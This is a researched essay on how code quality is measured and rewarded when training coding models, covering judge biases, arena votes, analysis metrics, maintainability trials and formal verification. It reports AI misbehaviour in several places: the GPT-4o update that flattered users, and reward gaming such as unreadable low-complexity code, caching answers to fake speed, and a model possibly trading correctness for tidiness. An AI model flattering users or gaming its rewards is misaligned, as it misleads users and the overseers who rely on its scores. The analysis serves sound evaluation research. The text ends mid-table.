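In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) examined why judge models and developers make different choices. They collected about 500 real choices by developers from each of three settings. In code completion, developers picked one of two suggestions for the file they were working on. In chat, they compared two answers to a question. In editing, they selected some code, described a change and chose between two results.

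Thirteen judge models, including reward models, then predicted the choices. Each judge received every pair in both orders, because many judges favour a program based on its position in the pair. The agreement figures below count only pairs on which the judge chose the same program both times.

| Setting | Best judge agreed with the developer | Majority of human annotators agreed | Judges gave too much weight to | Judges gave too little weight to |
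|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68% | 83% | Whether the code's logic fits the task | Clarity |
| Chat | 67% | 70% | Explanations of the code | Detail specific to the problem |
| Editing | 56% | 67% | | Clarity |

The human figures come from only 30 examples per setting, so the true rate for editing, measured at 67%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Even so, other people often disagreed with the developer's choice, so no judge could be expected to match it every time. The judges' figures are inflated because they leave out pairs on which a judge's answers were inconsistent. The prompts for the general-purpose judges included instructions to ignore order and length. The scores imply that Atla Selene 1, a model trained for judging, gave a usable and consistent answer on only about 36% of chat pairs.

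To find out what influenced the choices, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting, using GPT-4o and three engineers' written explanations. They used GPT-5.1 to determine which program in each pair did better on each criterion, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each criterion influenced the developers and each judge. The criteria from the three settings formed 16 recurring themes, six of which appeared in every setting: clarity, conciseness, correctness, modular structure, error handling and attention to the user's needs.

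One completion task was to calculate, for each day, how many consecutive days a share price had stayed at or below its current level. One suggestion set the first day's answer explicitly and started its loop on the second day, while the other handled the first day inside the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judge models that gave consistent answers chose the other, which had shorter logic.

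The study reports 35 cases in which a particular judge weighted a criterion differently from developers. Testing 13 judges on 30 criteria meant 390 comparisons, so about 20 such cases would be expected by chance. The pooled results are more convincing, because 8 of the 30 criteria still showed a significant difference when the researchers combined the judges.

These results are evidence against a single standard of good code. A completion has to fit a file whose conventions the developer knows, while a chat answer has to address the developer's problem without too much explanation. A reward model that learned one fixed weighting of such criteria would suit some uses better than others.

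But a judge model that disagrees with developers is not always worse. In code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the logic fitted the task. If developers sometimes accept clear code that is wrong, a judge trained to agree with them more closely would accept more of it. Mittal and colleagues measured agreement with developers' choices and did not test which program worked, so their results cannot show how often developers accept such code.

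### What votes add to tests

The best argument for votes is that people care about things that tests don't measure. The person voting usually wrote the request and knows what it was for. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 developers who chose between code suggestions in their own editors. The resulting ranking of models differed notably from the rankings on standard benchmarks. A benchmark that ranks models differently is missing something that affects developers' choices, though the difference does not prove that the developers chose better programs.

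In *SWE-IF* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure part of what is missing. They wrote 30 instructions about style and structure that a program can check. One limits lines to 79 characters, another allows at most two branches in each function, and a third requires a particular format for documentation. They added these instructions to two existing benchmarks, one of practical programming tasks and one of contest problems, and tested 31 models.

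The researchers measured human preference by the models' ratings on LMArena's coding questions in September 2025, which were based on more than 800,000 votes. One of the 31 models had no rating. They combined each model's score for correctness with its score for following a single instruction, and tried every possible weighting. A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings better than either score alone on both benchmarks.

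The published scores of 22 of the models on the practical tasks give a correlation with the ratings of 0.66 for correctness, 0.64 for following an instruction and 0.73 for a mixture that gives the instruction score 40% of the weight. These correlations are fairly strong, but even the mixture accounts for only about half of the variation in ratings.

The improvement from 0.66 to 0.73 is modest, and some of it comes from the method. Zhong and colleagues chose the best weighting using the same ratings they wanted to predict, and because the options included using either score alone, the best mixture could not do worse than either. The voters also had not given these instructions. Newer models tend to be better at many things at once, so following instructions may simply be a good sign of a capable model. The study supports measuring both qualities but does not show that voters reward short lines.

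On practical tasks, how well a model followed instructions predicted the order of the ratings better than correctness did, but on contest problems correctness was the better predictor. With five style instructions in the prompt, the models solved about 6% fewer of the practical tasks than they did without them.

### Correcting votes for length and formatting

Answers win some votes through their presentation. LMArena publishes ratings with and without "style control", a correction for answer length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The correction adds the differences in length and formatting between the two compared answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the formula then gives an estimate of how many votes a longer or more heavily formatted answer gains, and only the remainder counts towards the model's strength.

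The correction moved some of the coding ratings listed by Zhong and colleagues a long way.

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1430 | 1481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1468 | 1470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1422 | 1419 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1337 | 1418 |

Without the correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 85 points, which means voters would be expected to prefer it 62% of the time. With the correction, the two were nearly level. Claude 4 Opus rose from fifth to first among the 30 rated models. A company using this table could choose a different model depending on whether it looked at the corrected or uncorrected ratings.

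Neither column is right in every case. An answer may be longer because it handles an extra case, and the correction then takes away credit it deserved. The effect of presentation also varies between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control to its search ranking by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in some comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected for this in four rankings, but not in Code Arena.

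Comments in code are harder to classify. In one of Mittal and colleagues' examples, a developer preferred an edit with more comments and less error handling, while the judge preferred the opposite. Comments help the next programmer, so a preference for them is reasonable, but they can also make weak code look careful. In a web app, appearance is part of what the user asked for, and counting words or headings can't show whether an attractive design hides weak code.

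### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Training had given too much weight to users' approval, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

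Users' feedback differs from the ratings that paid contractors give in ordinary RLHF. Contractors usually compare answers using written guidelines and have no personal stake in being told that an idea is good. Users rate answers to their own questions, if they rate them at all. But they know what they wanted and may find out whether the answer worked, which is why Cursor and Alibaba's Qwen team use their reactions to train coding models. A thumbs-up given right after reading an answer comes too early to show whether it worked.

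## Measuring quality from the code itself and from later changes

Votes and reviews record what people think of code when it is new. Developers can also measure quality without asking for opinions. A tool can score the code in about a second, or a team can wait and record how much work it takes to change the code.

A good measure should agree with skilled judges, at least on code where those judges agree with each other. It should also predict later work, such as the hours colleagues spend fixing and extending the code, since saving those hours is the main reason to want tidy code. And it should still do both after a company has trained a model to score well on it, which is difficult because measures tend to become less reliable once they are used as targets (Goodhart's law).

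### Qualities that conflict

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, listed eight qualities in its 2011 edition: functional suitability (which includes correctness), performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. The 2023 edition calls usability "interaction capability" and portability "flexibility", and adds safety.

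Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. Suppose an online shop calculates each product's price with tax every time a customer opens a page. Storing the results would make the site faster, which improves performance efficiency, but it would also make the program harder to maintain, because whoever changes the tax rule would also have to find and replace every stored price.

The parts of a single quality can also conflict. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard's five parts of maintainability as modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. A developer interviewed for *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) described a conflict between two of them in a Java method that returned an abstract type, a general category that covers several specific kinds of object. This made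 the system easier to extend but the method harder to understand, because a reader had to work out which kinds of object it could return. Anyone who combines the parts into a single quality score has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### A score that improves as the code gets worse

One of the oldest scores is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent routes through a piece of code. To calculate it for a function, draw each step as a point and each possible move from one step to the next as an arrow. With E arrows and N points, the complexity is

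E − N + 2.

In ordinary code this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The following Python function calculates the price of posting a parcel:

```python
def postage(kg, express):
    if kg <= 1:
        price = 3
    elif kg <= 5:
        price = 6
    else:
        price = 10
    if express:
        price = price * 2
    return price
```

The function has eight steps: three decisions, four lines that set the price, and the final return. Ten arrows connect them, so its complexity is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4.

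Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0 in arithmetic, so a programmer can remove every decision:

```python
def postage(kg, express):
    return (3 + 3*(kg > 1) + 4*(kg > 5)) * (1 + express)
```

This version returns the same prices and has a complexity of 1, the lowest possible, but it is harder to follow. The price of 10 for a heavy parcel no longer appears in the code, so a reader has to add 3, 3 and 4 to find it. Raising the middle price from 6 to 7 takes one edit in the first version. In this version, a programmer has to change the second 3 to a 4 and the original 4 to a 3, or heavy parcels will become more expensive too.

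Cyclomatic complexity is more useful as a guide to testing. A score of 4 means four well-chosen tests are enough to exercise every branch. But the second version has a score of 1 and still needs tests for three weight bands and two delivery speeds.

SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, introduced a rival score called Cognitive Complexity in 2017. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow of the code and more for nesting, so a condition inside a loop adds two points instead of one. This better fits the experience of reading nested code, but the second postage function still scores zero because it has no branches or loops. A model rewarded for a low score on either measure could learn to write code like that function.

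### How well metrics predict understanding

Most metrics are weak predictors of how well people will understand code, even when nobody wrote the code to score well on them. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, line length, the quality of names and documentation, and the reader's experience. They asked 63 people to each study up to eight of 50 Java methods. Thirteen were professional developers, and most of the rest were students. Participants could look at related code and search the web. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it with the code hidden.

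Across 444 attempts, the strongest correlation between any metric and any measure of understanding was about 0.16. Of the 73 metrics left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 had practically no correlation with understanding. Combining metrics in a statistical model raised the correlation to at most 0.37. That model's prediction of how many of the three questions a person would answer correctly was typically off by about one.

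Differences between readers explain part of this failure. Understanding varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short lines of code that fetch a web cookie. The names are clear and the layout is tidy, so existing readability models would rate the code readable. But a programmer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing.

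Readability models learn from people's ratings of code, and those ratings can be wrong. Participants in the 2019 study said they understood the method in about 69% of attempts. In nearly three in ten of those attempts (about 20% of all attempts), they answered at most one of the three questions correctly. One of the five developers interviewed said he had understood a method, then noticed while explaining it that he did not know why it contained a loop.

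Cognitive Complexity has better evidence behind it. SonarSource originally supported it with a 77% acceptance rate, based on whether teams in 22 open-source projects fixed the code the tool flagged. That shows developers act on the warnings, but they might do the same for a bad metric. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations.

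| What the experiments measured | Correlation with Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|
| Time taken to understand the code | 0.54 |
| People's ratings of how understandable it was | −0.29 |
| Correct answers about the code | −0.13 |

People spent longer on code with a higher score and rated it as less understandable, but they were hardly less accurate. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for the difficulty by taking more time, which would still cost a company money.

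The gap between 0.54 and 0.16 overstates the newer metric's advantage. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each piece of code before calculating correlations, which removes most of the differences between readers, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues used individual attempts. Longer code also tends to contain more branches and take longer to read, so some of the correlation with time may be due to length. The correlation with time also varied across individual experiments, from −0.03 to 0.94.

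Comparing two pieces of code seems easier than scoring one. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained simple statistical models on about 12,500 human measurements of 150 pieces of Java code. When the models predicted how understandable a single piece was, they beat naive guesses, such as always giving the most common answer, by at most 33% on average and often did worse. When they predicted which of two pieces people would find easier to understand, the average improvement over naive guesses reached 138% for a group's judgement and 75% for an individual developer's.

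This is encouraging because training mostly requires judging which of several answers is better. But 12,100 of the measurements were students' readability ratings, so the models mainly learned to predict opinions. The pairs also consisted of unrelated pieces of code, whereas training would require comparing two solutions to the same problem, which may differ much less.

### Rewarding a clean report from analysis tools

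Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a quality score directly as a reward. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers combined existing analysis tools with their own checks, which covered maintainability, security, performance and reliability and flagged problems such as unused code, missing documentation and weak encryption.

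Each finding adds a penalty of 0.5 to 10, depending on its severity. If the penalties add up to W, the quality score is 1/(1 + W). In the total reward, this score has a weight of 50%, the share of tests passed has 30% and correct formatting of the answer has 20%.

With these weights, the published formula can favour broken code over working code. A correctly formatted program that fails every test but produces no findings earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. One that passes every test but has two low-severity findings, each with a penalty of 1, has a quality score of one third and earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.67.

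Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 artificial Python problems, with and without the quality score, and compared the results on new problems.

| Model | Quality without the reward | Quality with it | Tests passed without it | Tests passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 60% | 61% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 31% | 22% |

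The paper concludes that correctness did not decline, which is true of the two larger models but not of OLMo. OLMo was the weakest of the three at programming, so writing tidy code may have been an easier way for it to increase its reward than writing working code. With only one result per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took more care to protect correctness. They merged the rules of three widely used analysis tools into a list of 527. They had a model write many solutions to programming problems and kept those that passed all the tests. They then asked GPT-4 to repair one rule violation at a time with as small an edit as possible, and kept a repair only if it removed the violation and the program still passed its tests.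 This produced 3,106 pairs of working programs that differed in one violation.

Training taught the models to prefer the repaired program in each pair. It also penalised them for drifting from their original behaviour in parts of the code that the repair had not touched. Before training, DeepSeek-Coder solved 14.5% of the problems in one contest benchmark within five attempts. After training, it solved 17.7% with the penalty and 8.9% without it.

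On one benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs with no detected violations rose from 18.5% to 64.6%. Correctness changed little or improved for both models on all three benchmarks. Some of the new code was plainly better. For example, one problem was to count the places where the letters A, B and C appear at even intervals in a string. DeepSeek-Coder's original solution worked but put its test inside many nested loops and conditions. After training, the model used two loops and one combined condition.

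The large rise in the score is less impressive than it looks, because Lu and colleagues used the same 527 rules to prepare the training data and to grade the results. They say they wanted to know whether a model could learn to follow these rules on new problems, and their results show that it can. They did not test whether the code also improved when graded by rules they had not used in training.

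### What blinded reviewers added

In both studies, reviewers who didn't know which model had written each program preferred the code from the model trained on quality about 79% of the time. Robeyns and Aitchison found this preference in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Lu and colleagues found it in 78.9% of judgements by eight reviewers on 100 pairs. Their reviewers preferred the original model's code in 13.3% of judgements and saw no clear difference in the rest.

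These preferences are good evidence that the scores still reflected what programmers like. A model that had learned to write code like the second postage function would probably have lost these comparisons. But in the first study, reviewers saw only Qwen's code, which had also become more correct. In the second, reviewers received a refresher on coding standards and code smells (patterns that often make code hard to change) just before they started, which would have drawn their attention to the kinds of fault the training had removed.

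Neither result shows that the code is easier to maintain, because nobody had to maintain it. Reviewers and analysis tools can agree just because they follow the same conventions. Programmers learn that functions should have documentation and that unused imports look careless, and the tools have rules for both. Some of these conventions save work later, but others matter very little. For example, a tool can remove unused imports automatically at any time.

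Reviewers also saw short, separate programs. In a large system, much of the work of making later changes depends on decisions you can't see in any single function, such as whether the tax rate is defined in one place or in 20.

### Giving the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues directly measured later work on code. In the first phase of their trial, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web app for finding recipes. They produced 76 working solutions, 39 of them with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. About 95% of the participants across both phases were professionals.

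| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to make the change | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 37-minute gap in favour of the AI-assisted code had a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The trial found no evidence that AI help made the code harder to change, but it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also could not clearly detect an effect of the first developer's Java skill on the second developer's time, although few programmers would doubt that this skill matters.

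The experiment randomized who received which code but not who used AI. Volunteers in the first phase worked with or without AI, as they preferred, and more of the AI users were beginners in Java. Borg and colleagues adjusted for this in part of their analysis. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the recorded times leave out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing.

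The CodeHealth score in the table comes from CodeScene, the company that employs the study's lead author. CodeScene deducts points for more than 25 types of code smell, and its earlier research links the score to maintenance costs and defects. That is the right kind of evidence for a quality score, but it would be stronger if it came from researchers with no stake in the product.

CodeHealth would still be risky as a reward, because the score for a whole application is an average weighted by file size. If an application has 2,500 lines that score 8, adding 2,500 unneeded lines that score 10 raises its score to 9 without improving the existing code. One participant in the trial used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500, and got the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase. Roughly 90% of the addition was comments, tests and a large library. The extra lines may have been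 harmless, but someone has to maintain them.

How easy code is to change also depends on which change comes next. In the second phase, developers had to add a cost setting to the recipe search. Those who received AI-assisted code more often extended a long condition that already covered the search text and the cooking time, and 18% of them introduced a condition complex enough for CodeScene to flag, compared with 3% of those who received code written without AI. The code written without AI tended to use more small methods, so the developers who received it more often had to pass additional values between methods. A different request might have made either design look better.

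Trials like this are too slow and expensive for routine use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a trial would need nearly 800 people in the second phase. At the median times in the table, that is about 2,000 hours of programming to evaluate one change to one application.

Records from real projects offer larger samples but usually weaker measures. Borg and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by He and colleagues, which used 806 GitHub projects to examine the effects of adopting Cursor. Projects produced code much faster after adopting it, but code complexity and warnings from analysis tools also rose substantially. He and colleagues concluded that the early gains tend to give way to maintenance work. As explained above, complexity scores and warnings are only indirect evidence of that work.

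### Agents that build on their own code

AI agents can replace the second developer, which makes long sequences of changes practical. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps. The agent starts each step with the code it left after the previous one, and hidden tests check the new work and usually the old work too.

In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Version 5.1 has a single kind of number, so an agent can reasonably store all numbers the same way. Version 5.3 adds a separate kind for integers, which changes some results. The upgrade is fairly easy if the code that handles numbers is in one place, but if that code is scattered through the interpreter, the agent has to find and change every piece. A benchmark that stopped at 5.1 would give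 both designs the same score.

Zeng and colleagues tested nine models, with four attempts per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts. Across all nine models, the share of steps passed fell from 41% in the first fifth of a task to 28% in the last fifth. Agents passed 70% of steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. Zeng and colleagues describe five other benchmarks from 2026 with sequences of dependent changes, and performance also declined on all of them as work accumulated.

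The decline may have causes other than poor code. Later steps may simply be harder. An agent that fails a step may also start the next one without a feature it needs, even if the rest of its code is tidy. A task that is hard for a model at one step is also likely to be hard at the next, which would produce runs of successes and failures even if the earlier code had no effect. To separate these causes, researchers could start some agents from a correct reference solution at each step, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work.

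Comparing maintainability would require another change to the design. Researchers could take programs by several models that had all passed the same step, and give each one to the same agent with the same next request. Apart from chance, differences in the agent's success, time and cost would then come from the code it was given. But this would measure how easily that agent can change the code. People might find different code easy to change, since an agent can read in seconds a hundred scattered lines that a person would take an hour to find.

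Such a test would also take a lot of computing time. *Multi-step SWE* allows two to four hours per step, so a single attempt at all 69 tasks can take up to about 1,300 hours. Agents usually stop well before the limit, but a training run needs far more attempts than a benchmark does.

A reward based on later changes would also be subject to Goodhart's law. If the change requests in training were always of the same kinds, a model could learn to prepare for them. It might add settings and extension points everywhere, which would make the expected changes easy but leave colleagues with a larger program to understand. Varying the requests and keeping some hidden would make this kind of preparation harder.

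### What can be measured, and how well

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides preferences about code into those with a best answer that someone can verify and those without one. It puts correctness, security and code smells in the first group, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in the second. But verifying a best answer is different from measuring a quality. Even if nobody knows whether a program is as fast as it could be, a timer can reliably show which of two programs is faster on a given set of inputs. An analysis tool can confirm that a function contains no listed code smells, but the function may still be hard to change.

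Developers can therefore measure speed on chosen inputs, the number of tests passed and compliance with a fixed rule quite precisely. These measurements still need protection against cheating once a model optimises for them. While designing *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues tried to cheat their own speed tests and found that a program could appear to run an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its answers and returning them when the same inputs came up again. Their genuine solution was 38 times faster. To prevent this cheating, they now change the inputs on every timed call.

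The time a typical colleague will need to understand or change a piece of code is much harder to measure. Metrics give a rough estimate, and a comparison between two versions is probably more reliable than a score for one. The best evidence comes from timing people on a specific change, and it takes several people because the differences between them are so large.

The changes code will need and the qualities that deserve priority depend on the project. A company that revises its postage prices every month should choose the first version of the postage function. A program that prices millions of parcels at once might do better with the second, because a numerical library can apply the same arithmetic to a whole list of weights in one operation.

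## Writing down what a program must do

Tests, reviews and timed changes depend on somebody having decided what the program should do. Writing that decision down in full is hard, even for a task as familiar as sorting a list.

Suppose a specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The obvious repair is to require the same items as in the input. But a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 arguably returns the same items, so the specification has to count them. That leaves two conditions:

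1. For any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j.
2. Every item appears in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

If the items are whole numbers, only one list satisfies both conditions, so the conditions determine the output, but not everything else a user might care about.

| A program that meets both conditions | A requirement that excludes it |
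|---|---|
| Tries every possible ordering until one is in order, which could take 77 years for 20 items at a billion orderings a second | A limit on running time |
| Makes a thousand copies of the list while it works | A limit on memory |
| Sorts a shop's orders by customer, but scrambles the date order within each customer | Equal items keep their original order |
| Crashes if one price is missing | A rule for bad input |
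| Sorts the list and emails it to a stranger | A ban on other effects |

Someone had to think of each program on the left before writing the requirement on the right. An author who doesn't think of a missing price won't write a rule for one, and an instruction in a coding model's training data can have the same gap. Some requirements, such as readability, are hard to express in logic at all.

Researchers often deliberately leave matters such as run-time errors and memory use out of specifications. For example, *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a relation between input and output alone, which excludes both.

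### What tests can establish

A failed test can prove a program wrong, but passed tests cover only the inputs tried, and trying every input is rarely possible. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible lists of two 64-bit numbers, so testing a sorting program on all of them would take about 10²² years at a billion tests a second. Testers therefore pick inputs where mistakes are likely, such as an empty list, or use random inputs to estimate how often the program fails on similar inputs.

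A tester can also turn the specification into a test by generating random lists and checking the two conditions on each output. This saves working out the expected answers by hand. But the test has the same gaps as the specification. If it checks only the first condition, the program that returns an empty list will pass however many lists are tried.

### Why no tool can judge every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. This result, known as Rice's theorem, rules out a tool that would make testing unnecessary by reading any program and reporting whether it sorts correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a tool can easily report whether a program contains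 an "if" statement.

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input correctly. The new program works only if P finishes. A tool that could judge every sorting program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

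Despite the theorem, people can still prove that a particular program sorts correctly. A tool can even be right every time it approves a program, as long as it may sometimes answer "don't know" or reject a program that works.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal verification, a person or a model writes a specification in logic and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks the proof. The specification usually has a precondition, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what must then be true of the output. The proof covers every valid input.

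A letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, which the journal Communications of the ACM printed in November 1979, discusses a program that sorts 100 numbers. The program compares the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward one position. If not, it swaps them and moves back one position, or forward if it is already at the start. It stops when I reaches 100. Because I can decrease as well as increase, it isn't obvious that the program ever stops.

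The letter's argument uses the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, U. Consider the quantity

2U − I + 99.

Moving forward without a swap lowers the quantity by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, so swapping and moving back also lowers the quantity by 1, and a swap at the start lowers it by 3. The quantity is a whole number and can't fall below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop.

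The rest of the proof is easier. The numbers up to position I are always in order, so when I reaches 100, the whole list is in order. Swaps never add or remove a number, so the second condition holds too. This short proof covers every possible list of 100 numbers.

Once a computer has checked a proof that a program meets its specification, nobody has to trust a reader's opinion of the code. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what users want and whether the proof's assumptions hold on a real machine.

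### 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a proof that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires.

| Part of seL4 | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2.2 person-years, including a prototype |
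| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including new tools |

According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Before verification began in earnest, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the detailed design, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

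The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. The seL4 project has since reduced these assumptions by extending its proofs to the binary code that the processor runs. But Klein and colleagues acknowledged that no proof could guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They wrote that a cynic might say the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification, but replied that the specification is easier to reason about and, when both are written in the same notation, a third as long as the code.

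### Where verified systems still had bugs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several servers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
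| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A check repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching for more than eight months. Verification seems to have worked very well where it applied. However, three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs outside the systems' own code and specifications, which were their focus.

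The other specification bug resembles the sorting program that returns an empty list. A system called IronFleet could recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. Without the feature, a payment system could charge a customer twice if their app resent a request after a reply was lost. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this protection and did not consider it part of the guarantee they had set out to prove.

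In one of the 11 bugs, a server could run out of stack memory and crash while preparing missing entries for another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The crashing code came from a verified function, but the proof had not covered memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for weak specifications by disabling parts of a program and checking whether it still passes verification. A tester could similarly replace a sorting program with code that returns an empty list. If the replacement passes, the specification is too weak, but even if it fails, other incorrect programs might still pass.

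### The argument over whether verification could work

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare hoped that, once program, compiler and hardware were all proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as quoted in a later column in Communications of the ACM.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought formally verifying real programs was hopeless. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining the proof to colleagues, reworking it and using the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do that with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. Real specifications were also long and kept changing. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Users' wishes also start out informal, so somebody has to translate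 them into logic, and no formal proof can cover that step.

The replies printed that November were divided. The letter with the sorting program pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, and that people could come to trust verifiers too. Leslie Lamport compared a program without a demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture, and wanted the journal to require such demonstrations for the programs it published. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, replied that a specification written for a computer is another program, with the same kinds of mistake. A verifier could therefore show only that the two programs agreed, not that either was what people wanted.

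Even the letter defending verification conceded the point about translation. It distinguished program correctness, which people can prove, from specification correctness, which they can't. According to the letter, the remaining bugs could be expected to resemble the behaviour of workers who slow a business down by following every rule exactly. For example, a verified program might send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

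De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report success on a complex real-life program. seL4 proved them wrong, and because a computer checked the proof, its length mattered much less than they had expected. Their worry about changing software was more justified. Adding one simple feature to seL4 took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time. But another change, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to reverify. Their objection about translating users' wishes into logic still applies.

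### Models that write proofs and specifications

AI models can now do much of the proving. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages for verified programming and asked models to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an easier task, verification in Dafny alone, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

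*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on 303 C functions. The models received the intended behaviour either in ordinary language or in formal descriptions of varying completeness. Only 31.4% of their 2,727 outputs passed verification, and the most complete formal descriptions gave the best results.

A program can pass verification even when its specification is wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications separately by asking models to write them for 581 programming-contest problems. One illustration in the paper uses a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number isn't there. A specification that accepts any position holding the number is too weak, so a wrong program can pass verification. One that never accepts −1 is too strong, so a correct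 program will fail.

The researchers ran each specification on examples, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification had to accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
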